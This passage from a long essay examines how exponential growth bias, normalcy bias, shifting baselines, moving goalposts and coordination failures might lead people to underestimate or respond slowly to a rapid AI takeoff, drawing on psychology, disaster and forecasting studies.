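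People extrapolated growth less accurately when they saw more data points. In Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), 128 psychology students saw the same rise as three, five or seven numbers. Those who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven. This is probably because people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers cover the same rise. β was close to zero in every group, so the students who saw three numbers were readier to guess high, not more sensitive to growth. If the same thing happens with AI, frequent small releases could make progress look slower than rare large ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

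Presenting exponential change as a falling series made people's estimates more accurate. When Timmers and Wagenaar asked Utrecht students to continue such series, the typical student accounted for more than half of the growth rate, and the best quarter were about right. They suggest, for example, describing population growth by the land left per person. An AI company could similarly report how fast the cost of a fixed task is falling.

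### The bias outside the laboratory

These students had 20 or 30 seconds for each problem and nothing to gain from a good answer. Later research looked at financial decisions. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Someone who overlooks this might say 20%. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

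A wrong answer to that question could also come from poor arithmetic. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), therefore gave a representative sample of Americans ten questions about the value of investments and paid them for accuracy. The participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. If i is the growth in each period and T is the number of periods, a person whose accuracy is a expects each dollar to become

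(1 + a × i)^T + (1 − a) × i × T

Someone with an a of 1 compounds correctly, and someone with an a of 0 expects money to grow by the same number of dollars every period. About a third of the participants had an a of 0, the median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1. Neither age nor education predicted accuracy, and a graph meant to correct the error made no difference.

People with exponential-growth bias may also not look for help. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*) found that people overestimated how well they could answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

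To see how much this could matter for AI, suppose that METR's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would double six times in two years, growing 64-fold. Over the last four months it rose from 8 hours to 16. Extending that rise in a straight line adds 8 hours every four months, so the horizon would grow only fourfold in two years. The table compares these answers with what the two formulas predict.

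| How someone extrapolates | Growth in two years | The horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct compounding | 64-fold | 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work |
| Median accuracy in Levy and Tasoff (a = 0.6) | 19-fold | About 310 hours, or two months |
| No compounding (a = 0) | 7-fold | 112 hours, or nearly three weeks |
| Straight line through the last step | 4-fold | 64 hours, or eight working days |
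| Typical guess from numbers in 1975 (β = 0.2, α = 1) | 2.3-fold | About 37 hours, or less than a week |

An official who expects AI to handle eight-day rather than six-month tasks in two years will probably underestimate h, the chance in the waiting rule that a response comes too late, and so wait too long.

### What corrected the error

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on a danger people cared about. In the second half of March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020).

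In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. So people can underestimate how fast a danger is growing without underestimating its size.

In the second study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people make this mistake and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates followed the true curve more closely than those of the other participants. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Those who worked through the prediction in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made a single guess.

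Both corrections also increased support for social distancing. The statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the change in estimates, and Lammers and colleagues asked about opinions but didn't measure behavior. They suspect that fear of the virus and constant news coverage explain why the corrections worked, since most earlier attempts had failed. In the 1970s, for example, working year by year didn't help because people multiplied by the same number each time, and that number was too small. In the 2020 study, participants knew the doubling time and each step was one doubling, so they only had to multiply by two.

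The way growth is expressed can greatly affect how well people predict it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to predict the size of an epidemic that would reach about a million cases. When the question gave a growth rate of 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000 and 90% of people showed the bias. When it gave a doubling time of three days, which is nearly the same speed, the median was 256,000 and 67% showed the bias. Logarithmic charts, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line, also help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants came closer to the true values with a logarithmic scale than with an ordinary one. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found the same with 521 people, and less bias among those who knew more mathematics.

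People were even worse at judging the benefit of slowing growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele asked people how many cases would be prevented by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. When growth was described in doubling times instead, the median rose to 82,000, still less than a tenth of the correct answer. Depending on the wording, 66% or 76% of people gave an answer smaller than the gap between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth, so underestimating growth was only part of the problem.

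If officials make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate both h and b, the net benefit of responding to a real takeoff. They might then reject a measure that slows the research loop a little, even though slowing each doubling slightly could gain a lot of time. This is a guess based on research on epidemics, and nobody has tested it on AI policy.

### Do AI forecasters show the bias?

Professional forecasters usually have hours to think, use spreadsheets and plot AI progress on logarithmic charts. Expertise may help too. Econlib (2009) describes a study in which about 90% of participants underestimated the cumulative effect of extra economic growth, but experts did so less. But Lammers and colleagues cite research in which the bias persisted among people with mathematical training or experience of growth. No published experiment seems to test AI experts on these tasks, so the best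 evidence is their forecasting record.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and 80 experts. The institute's 2025 accuracy update found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the field had put it at 8.6%. Both groups had also given low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on several benchmarks.

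This shows that the forecasters were too cautious, but not that exponential growth bias was the cause. A benchmark score can't compound past 100%, and a gold medal is a single event. The forecasters may also have failed to foresee reasoning models or the surge in investment, which they couldn't have predicted by extending a curve correctly. A better test would be to ask people for a doubling time and, separately, for the value they expect in two years. If they gave a doubling time of four months but predicted fourfold growth, they would be neglecting compounding, unless they also expected growth to slow.

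The institute's experts remained cautious when surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts who underestimate benchmark results could still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

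In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expected the first general AI system to be about 50 years away. By December 2024, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they gave it an even chance of arriving by 2031. Forecasters who neglect compounding should repeatedly have to move their dates earlier, but by July 2026 the Metaculus date had moved later, to October 2032.

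The later date doesn't mean the earlier forecast was too optimistic. If general AI has the same chance of arriving each year, its expected date moves back by a year for every year it doesn't arrive. In the nineteen months between the two forecasts, the date moved back between ten months and just under two years, so the remaining wait barely changed. The Metaculus question also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI research accelerates. Forecasters have clearly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks since 2022, but there is no good evidence that they are still consistently misjudging when general AI will arrive.

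### When the curve bends

People can also make the opposite mistake by extending an exponential trend after it has started to level off. Schonger and Sele note that most things that grow exponentially eventually reach a limit, so a curve that flattens may describe the long run better.

A correction can quickly go out of date. Lammers and colleagues warned people that the number of US coronavirus cases "doubles and keeps doubling every three days", which was about right in March. The country had roughly 200,000 cases at the end of that month. At that rate, 11 more doublings over 33 days would have pushed the total above the entire US population by early May. The actual count by then was a little over a million.

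Early data may not show whether a limit is near. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first nearly doubles every four months, but can never exceed 20. A standard curve for this kind of growth, the logistic curve, gives

y = 20 / (1 + 19 × 2^(−n))

where n is the number of four-month periods. After four months it is only 5% below a pure exponential, and after eight months 13% below. After two years it is at about 15. The exponential forecast of 64 is too high by a factor of about four, and the straight-line forecast of 4 is too low by about the same factor.

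People who expect a trend to slow may therefore have learned something useful from other trends. Good reasons to expect AI progress to slow include a shortage of chips, a lack of data and research tasks that people still have to do, but not a feeling that 64-fold growth is too large to be true. Forecasters can show which kind of reason they are relying on by stating the doubling time they assume, calculating the growth one doubling at a time, and saying which limit they expect to end it and when.

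### How people respond to warnings of disaster

Even people who understand the numbers may not believe that something extraordinary is happening, and research on disasters suggests that this is a common first reaction. *Social Processes in Disaster* (1969), by the sociologist Thomas Drabek, draws on interviews with 278 families who had to leave their homes suddenly when a flood struck Denver in June 1965. They typically responded to a warning with disbelief, then tried to confirm it by asking the police, telephoning relatives, turning to another radio station or going to look at the river. Some left only because relatives offered them a place to stay.

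In *The Continuity Principle* (1994), the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term "normalcy bias" for the tendency to underestimate how likely or severe a disruption will be. They also described an "abnormalcy bias", the tendency to underestimate how well people will cope in a disaster. Abnormalcy bias can make normalcy bias worse, because officials who expect panic may withhold the warning that would persuade people to act.

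Survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack also delayed leaving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology interviewed 803 of them by telephone. The journalist Amanda Ripley, drawing on the institute's research, reported that survivors waited six minutes on average before heading for the stairs, and some waited as long as 45. At least 70% talked to other people first. Many also collected belongings or made phone calls.

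Hindsight can make these delays look irrational. At about 9 a.m., after a plane had hit the North Tower, people in the South Tower heard an announcement that their building was safe and they could return to their offices. The second plane hit the South Tower about three minutes later. Anyone who stayed because of the announcement was trusting the people responsible for their safety rather than refusing to believe in danger. Most people who delayed still survived, and over 99% of those below the floors that the planes hit got out.

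### Is normalcy bias a single bias?

"Normalcy bias" covers several kinds of behaviour that may have different causes. Someone who delays may not believe the warning, may believe it but want to know what to do, or may be waiting for family members. People also look to one another for cues, and may stay in a room filling with smoke because nobody else is moving. Researchers have no agreed measure of normalcy bias comparable to β or a, so they often infer it from a delay that turned out badly.

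These studies also mostly cover warnings that came true. They are probably more likely to include a family that ignored a warning before a flood than one that ignored ten false alarms. This makes disbelieving a warning look more harmful than it usually is.

Checking first can be sensible when most alarms are false, but a habit that works well for fire alarms could work badly for a takeoff. In the waiting rule, the threshold for acting at once rises with the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm (s) and falls with the chance that it makes the response too late (h). Suppose that two minutes of checking an office fire alarm would expose 90% of false alarms and, in a real fire, would have a 1% chance of making the escape too late. If c / b is 1 to 9, as in the running example, leaving without checking is better only when the chance of a real fire is above about 91%. With a takeoff, new evidence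 may expose few false alarms, and every month of delay can matter more than the last. If s is 10% and h is 20%, the threshold falls to about 5%.

A record of false alarms can make people too slow to act on a real warning. About three quarters of US tornado warnings in the 2000s were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different records and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's recent false-alarm rate raised expected tornado deaths by between 12% and 29%. This suggests that residents learn from how reliable warnings have been, which a fixed bias would not explain, and that more of them die as a result when a real tornado comes.

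No study seems to have shown that AI experts suffer from normalcy bias. It would have to find that they dismiss warnings more often than the past accuracy of those warnings justifies. That accuracy depends on the kind of warning. Predictions that AI will soon pass a particular benchmark have often come true earlier than forecasters expected, but predictions that general AI will arrive by a particular year have repeatedly failed, including Elon Musk's for 2025. Someone who has heard many of these failed predictions has good reason to doubt the next one, but the failures are a poor reason to dismiss a measured rise in how much research AI does.

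The analogy with disasters has other weaknesses. Residents of a flood zone hear one warning about water they can see, while AI experts receive a stream of technical reports about something nobody has seen. Experts may be less prone to disbelief because they follow the subject closely, or more prone because their careers and investments depend on things continuing as they are. AI progress may also seem ordinary for a different reason, which is that people's baseline may shift as the changes build up. Findings from floods and burning buildings are a good reason to check whether AI experts and officials are reacting too slowly, but they can't show that any particular expert who doubts a takeoff is biased.

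## Does gradual change make rapid progress seem normal?

Gradual normalization happens when people's baseline shifts as change accumulates, so that large changes stop seeming remarkable. Writers often explain it with the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays and cooks in cool water that is heated slowly. Some nineteenth-century experiments seemed to support the story. Heinzmann in 1872 and Fratscher in 1875 heated the water by less than 0.2 °C a minute and reported frogs that never tried to leave. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz had found in 1869 that an intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C, but he was heating the water by nearly 4 °C a minute.

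Biologists now reject the story. The zoologist Victor Hutchison called it "entirely incorrect", because a frog in water that warms by about 1 °C a minute grows more and more active and jumps out if it can. In a 2018 test, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs left a heated dry container, at about the same body temperature however fast the container warmed. The slowest heating in that test was faster than Fratscher's, so the test doesn't quite refute him. Frogs are a poor guide to people anyway, and there is better evidence about people.

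### How quickly people stop remarking on change

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how long people keep remarking on unusual weather. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, then examined how the counts varied with local temperatures over the previous 15 years. People posted more when it was unusually cold, but after more than five years of the same cold they no longer did. The response to humid heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

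Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on the weather but hadn't adapted to it. The study can't show that they had stopped noticing, since someone may know that summers are hotter than they used to be and have nothing new to say about it.

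Anyone who remembers the AI models of two years ago will be impressed by today's, so a baseline that old would not hide progress. Normalization is a bigger danger if people compare each model with the one before it. The next table shows how much growth in METR's time horizon they would see.

| Compared with the models of | Horizon doubles every four months | Horizon doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
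| Two months ago | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| One year ago | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| Two years ago | 64-fold | 256-fold |

To someone who remembers only the past two months, the faster trend looks about 12% better than the slower one, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. To someone who remembers the past year, it looks twice as good. So a short memory can hide acceleration as well as the total amount of progress. This is a different mistake from exponential growth bias, which affects people's guesses about where a trend is going.

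The way data is presented also affects how people judge gradual change. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of its winter temperatures over 80 years, and half saw a graph of whether its lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong in both. On a ten-point scale, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, and the lake group rated it at 7.5. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

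In a second experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although neither kind of graph contained one. AI milestones, such as a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, resemble the lake data because each one either has or hasn't happened, while a capability index is more like the temperature data. Reporting milestones will probably make progress harder to ignore, but it could also make steady progress look like the start of a takeoff.

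### Forgetting the baseline and accepting the deviation

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they measured decline from a level that was already low. Pauly's essay was short and relied on anecdotes, but Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues later found the same pattern among 108 fishers in the Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

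AI companies could forget much faster than fisheries do, because they hire quickly. Someone who joined in 2026 has never worked there without coding agents. But AI has far better records than fishing did, and anyone can look up what a model scored in 2024.

Good records don't help if people know about every departure from the standard and accept each one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, engineers investigated the damage, found a reason to think the risk acceptable and recorded their decision. After that, damage raised concern only if it was worse than what they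 had already accepted. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but they couldn't prove the danger and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan's account is worrying for AI because she found that people mostly followed the rules. A company could investigate each rise in automation properly, judge it only slightly riskier than the last, and end up with a research loop it would never have approved in a single step. AI developers have already loosened some of their own safety commitments. But Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, and organisations also accept many small deviations that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI stopped some of its training in response to the Hugging Face break-in, rather than treating it as routine.

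### Baselines can also move towards alarm

People don't always grow less sensitive. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Students who saw fewer blue dots over time began to call purple dots blue. In other experiments, when threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject proposals they would have approved earlier. Neither warning people about the change in the dots nor paying them to be consistent stopped this.

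When blue dots became more common instead of rarer, students became less willing to call a dot blue. Their concept of blue shifted just as reliably when the mix of dots changed abruptly. So people may lose their sense of what is unusual even if progress comes in jumps, because that sense depends on how many striking things they have seen lately.

Later experiments showed limits to the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people learned after each answer whether they were right. As targets grew rare, these people became stricter about what counted as a target and missed more of them, the reverse of what Levari and colleagues saw. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed this strictness without making people see too many targets.

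People watching for a takeoff may not learn for years whether a sign was real. If the result with the dots applies here, an analyst looking for worrying signs will treat minor ones as serious in a quiet year and overlook serious ones in a year full of startling results. In terms of the action threshold, the analyst would assign the same evidence a higher likelihood ratio in the quiet year, even though its connection to a takeoff had not changed.

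### Chess, conversation and the "AI effect"

AI researchers have long complained that people stop believing a task requires intelligence once machines can do it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) calls this the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet." *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) quotes him to explain why American adults in its poll were reluctant to count everyday software, such as navigation apps, as AI.

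Relabelling can happen without anyone wanting to deny progress. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that useful discoveries soon became separate fields with their own names, which left outsiders wondering why AI itself had achieved so little.

Chess is an unclear example of moved goalposts, though it is the usual one. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could only play chess. That result refuted Hofstadter's assumption, so he had good reason to drop the standard. Other critics had never accepted chess as a test. Gonçalves reports that Alan Turing was happy to use it as an early test until 1949, when the scientists Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that chess was bound by rules and that a thinking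 machine would have to master language.

Turing answered with his imitation game, in which an interrogator converses by text with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century average interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When the model was told to adopt the persona of a particular kind of young person, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Without the persona they were right about 64% of the time, still below Turing's 70%.

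The same experiment also gives a reason to be less impressed. ELIZA, a simple scripted program from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in 23% of its games, so they were right in 77%. Turing's mark is therefore not far above what a very crude program can achieve in five minutes. Gonçalves replies that Turing ruled out machines built specifically to pass, and that ELIZA's scripts were tricks for doing so. He also asks who, before language models succeeded, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. That is a fair challenge to anyone who demanded language in place of chess and now dismisses language too, but it doesn't show that a model that converses well can also do research.

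One problem is that people test AI on tasks that are hard for humans. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments in which people treated success at such tasks as strong evidence of how well AI would do overall. A person who excels at chess or mathematics can usually also run an errand, but an AI that excels at them may not be able to. People who expect the same of AI will be disappointed repeatedly, and will honestly revise their standards each time. *Summits and Goalposts*, an online essay, compares these achievements to false summits and argues that people are too quickly accused of moving the goalposts.

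### Benchmarks that wear out

Recent benchmarks have lasted months rather than decades. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A test can't distinguish the best models once they all score almost 100%, so retiring it for that reason isn't evidence about whether the result was impressive.

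The result shows that a model can solve problems with definite answers that a program can check. Solving them doesn't require it to choose a worthwhile question or write a proof that others can follow. It is fair to mention that limit now because it was part of the design from the start. But anyone who cited the 5% in 2025 as evidence that AI couldn't do serious mathematics should count the 97.6% as evidence that it can.

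The ARC-AGI benchmarks are puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. Leading models scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in March 2025, and about 85% within a year. Replacing it didn't change the standard that its creator, François Chollet, had set before its release. In December 2024 he wrote that general AI would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That standard makes it important to track how long each new version stays hard for AI. The first version did so for about five years. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

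Replacing benchmarks can create a shifting baseline, even if every replacement is justified. Each new test starts near zero, so someone who reads only about the newest one will keep learning that AI fails almost completely. Benchmark developers could prevent this by publishing how long each earlier version took to go from its first score to saturation.

### When is it fair to drop a standard?

Suppose someone thinks that AI with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of passing a test and narrow AI a 10% chance. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 9. An AI system passes, but they discover that it used a shortcut, so they raise the chance for narrow AI to 60%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. They are right to be less impressed, but the result should still make them think it a little more likely that the system has general intelligence.

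They should also reconsider the earlier failures. Under the old numbers, narrow AI would fail 90% of the time and general AI only 10%, so each failure divided the odds of general intelligence by 9. Under the new numbers, each failure divides them by only 4. A critic who treated failure as strong evidence against general intelligence, but calls the same test meaningless once AI passes, is counting the test only when AI fails it.

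A few questions help to tell this from honest revision:

- Did critics raise the objection before AI passed?
- Does the objection predict something else that the system can't do, and does the system in fact fail at it?
- Would anyone have mentioned the same flaw if AI had failed?
- Do the critics name a new standard, and do they change their minds when AI meets it?

Polanyi and Jefferson do well on the first question, and Hofstadter's revision does well on the second, because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. The last question is the hardest to do well on, because it may take years to see whether someone keeps their word.

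The same test applies to signs of AI research automation. If a researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that coding ability would change their view, and now thinks it unimportant, they should be able to explain what they have learned since. They might say that human review became the bottleneck, which is a good explanation because others can check it. It would be a poor explanation to say that coding was never real research, unless they said so at the time.

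### Have people grown used to AI progress?

No published study seems to have measured this directly, in the public or among experts. The nearest experiments, by the psychologists Santoro and Monin, are about what people value. In one, which Stanford GSB describes, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees. Those who read about AI rated traits that AI seemed to lack, such as personality and morality, as more essential to being human. They did not rate logic or language, abilities AI had already shown, as less essential, so their reaction was milder than the AI effect as Gonçalves defines it.

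Santoro and Monin carried out the experiments before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they leave open whether people will become inured to AI advances. *Moving the Goal Posts*, a preprint about art, reports a similar shift after ChatGPT's release. Members of online art forums and professional reviewers began to give more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. In an experiment, people who first judged an AI-made sculpture did the same.

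Surveys of opinion are harder to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who say AI does better than people rose for only one task, help with homework, from 26% to 29%. That is a small change for a year in which AI improved so much. But Americans also became less favourable towards AI in general, so the answers may reflect distrust rather than habituation. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analysed 12,000 metaphors that Americans used for AI between May 2023 and August 2024 and found that how they thought and felt about it shifted substantially, but metaphors can't show whether each new advance surprised them less.

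People inside the AI industry believe that outsiders are failing to notice its progress. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026*, describes their frustration with critics who think that progress has stalled. Habituation could explain the critics' view, but so could the fact that many people use AI for tasks that older models already did well enough.

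A better study could use the same method as the one on weather. Researchers could count the posts about each new model per point it gains on a fixed index, adjust for the number of users, and check whether the result falls with successive models. They would also need to measure AI's effects on people's work separately, because fewer posts would be a bad sign only if those effects kept growing.

### What helps people keep a steady baseline

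Telling people to be careful is probably not enough, since warnings and payments had little effect in the dot experiments. Changing how the data is displayed does more. In several replications, including one with real lakes, Liu and colleagues found that people responded more strongly to yes-or-no data than to a temperature graph. Adding a trend line to the graph did not make the response as strong. But yes-or-no data also creates the illusion of a sudden shift, so anyone who presents AI milestones this way should show the underlying trend beside them.

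Writing predictions down has better support. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, most students overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A written record prevents this error, and it also allowed the Forecasting Research Institute to show that its forecasters had been too cautious about AI.

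In a larger test from medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit. Other things changed over the same years, but the size of the drop suggests that many researchers had been choosing their standard after seeing the results.

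A written prediction about AI should therefore state how likely each result is and what the author will conclude from it. Outside judges help only if they also decide in advance what each result would show. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel will decide. Unless the panel sets its criteria beforehand, it could change them after seeing the results as easily as anyone else.

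Using fixed reference dates is well reasoned but less tested. Moore and colleagues projected American temperatures through this century under a high-emissions scenario. The warming is very large relative to 1981–2010, but barely above zero relative to a baseline that moves as people's seems to, and by that moving baseline 26% of years feel cooler than expected. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fixed date changes how officials or researchers judge AI, but the arithmetic is the same. If the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic continues, an assessment that compares 2027 with 2026 would give a multiple of 1.0 (no change) instead of 1.9.

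## Why might worried actors still fail to act together?

The leaders of several AI companies could understand compounding growth, measure progress against a steady baseline and still fail to respond to a takeoff. Each might privately think a takeoff is likely enough to justify a pause. But a company that pauses alone may lose its lead and achieve little, so each leader's choice depends on what the others will do. If none of them knows that, they may all carry on.

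### The fire alarm argument

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, although it became thick enough to make people cough. If each person in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one person would have done so in over 98% of groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

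Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this experiment in 2017 to argue that there would never be a "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most fire alarms are false alarms, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He thinks people leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Everyone knows that the others have heard it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

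Yudkowsky argues that no AI milestone can do this, because people can always say that the task was easier than it looked. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples don't show how often experts are so badly surprised, because Yudkowsky picked them for the size of the surprise. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when a breakthrough really was fifty years away.

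He proposes a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. Would acting feel easy if everyone else gave the same probability as you and agreed that it justified the response? If so, your hesitation comes from what other people might think, and better evidence about AI may not remove it.

Latané and Darley instead favoured the explanation that people took one another's calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless. Students who didn't report it said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied paying much attention to the others in the room.

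Both explanations could apply to AI. An executive who is embarrassed to sound alarmed needs to know that others will take her worry seriously. If she isn't worried because her colleagues look calm, she needs to know what they think in private. The two problems also reinforce each other, because people who hide their fear make others underestimate the danger.

### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that people are often less cautious around others, but doubts that alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. All ten people killed by a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 were in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said that diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but thought they had time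 to finish eating.

Grace suspects that common knowledge is only a small part of why alarms work when they do. An alarm can also wake people up, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through, or give a cautious person something to point to besides her own judgment. In a school or university, somebody in authority will also be annoyed with anyone who stays. These effects can come in degrees, so a piece of evidence about AI can help people speak up a little without convincing everyone at once.

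Societies have also responded to ambiguous dangers without a single decisive event. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from colleagues, until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss the risks. Small groups also raised the problem of CFCs before the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support in 1976 for the theory that they were destroying the ozone layer. Several countries then banned them. Grace expects people to respond to AI similarly, by voicing a little concern, seeing how others react and then voicing more.

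One reply is that this history gives little comfort, because if nothing creates common knowledge of most dangers, that may explain why governments responded so poorly to COVID-19 and why global warming continues. Another reply is that schools teach children what to do when a fire alarm rings, but nobody has practised for an AI takeoff. Grace herself suspects that the world will coordinate on AI too late. Yudkowsky also expects groups to be too slow, but he thinks that anyone who waits for coordination will wait until the end, whereas she thinks people can speed it up.

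Real bystanders may also be more helpful than the smoke experiment suggests. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, in which bystanders usually intervened in public conflicts and someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But a fight is easier to recognise than smoke that might be steam, and early signs of a takeoff are more like the smoke.

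Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance, when caution isn't embarrassing, how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do. An institution can likewise choose a measurable sign and attach a response to it, even if Yudkowsky is right that no AI breakthrough will serve as an alarm by itself.

### Why private assurances can fail

Even without embarrassment, two companies can both know about a danger, and each know that the other knows, but still have a good reason not to act. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an extreme example that is easy to restate for two AI laboratories.

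Usually there is no danger, and both laboratories should continue. Sometimes laboratory A detects a danger. Each laboratory then gains 4 if both pause, but a laboratory that pauses alone loses 6. Continuing always gives 0. When A detects a danger, its computer automatically emails laboratory B. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. If B hears nothing, it assumes that there is no danger and continues.

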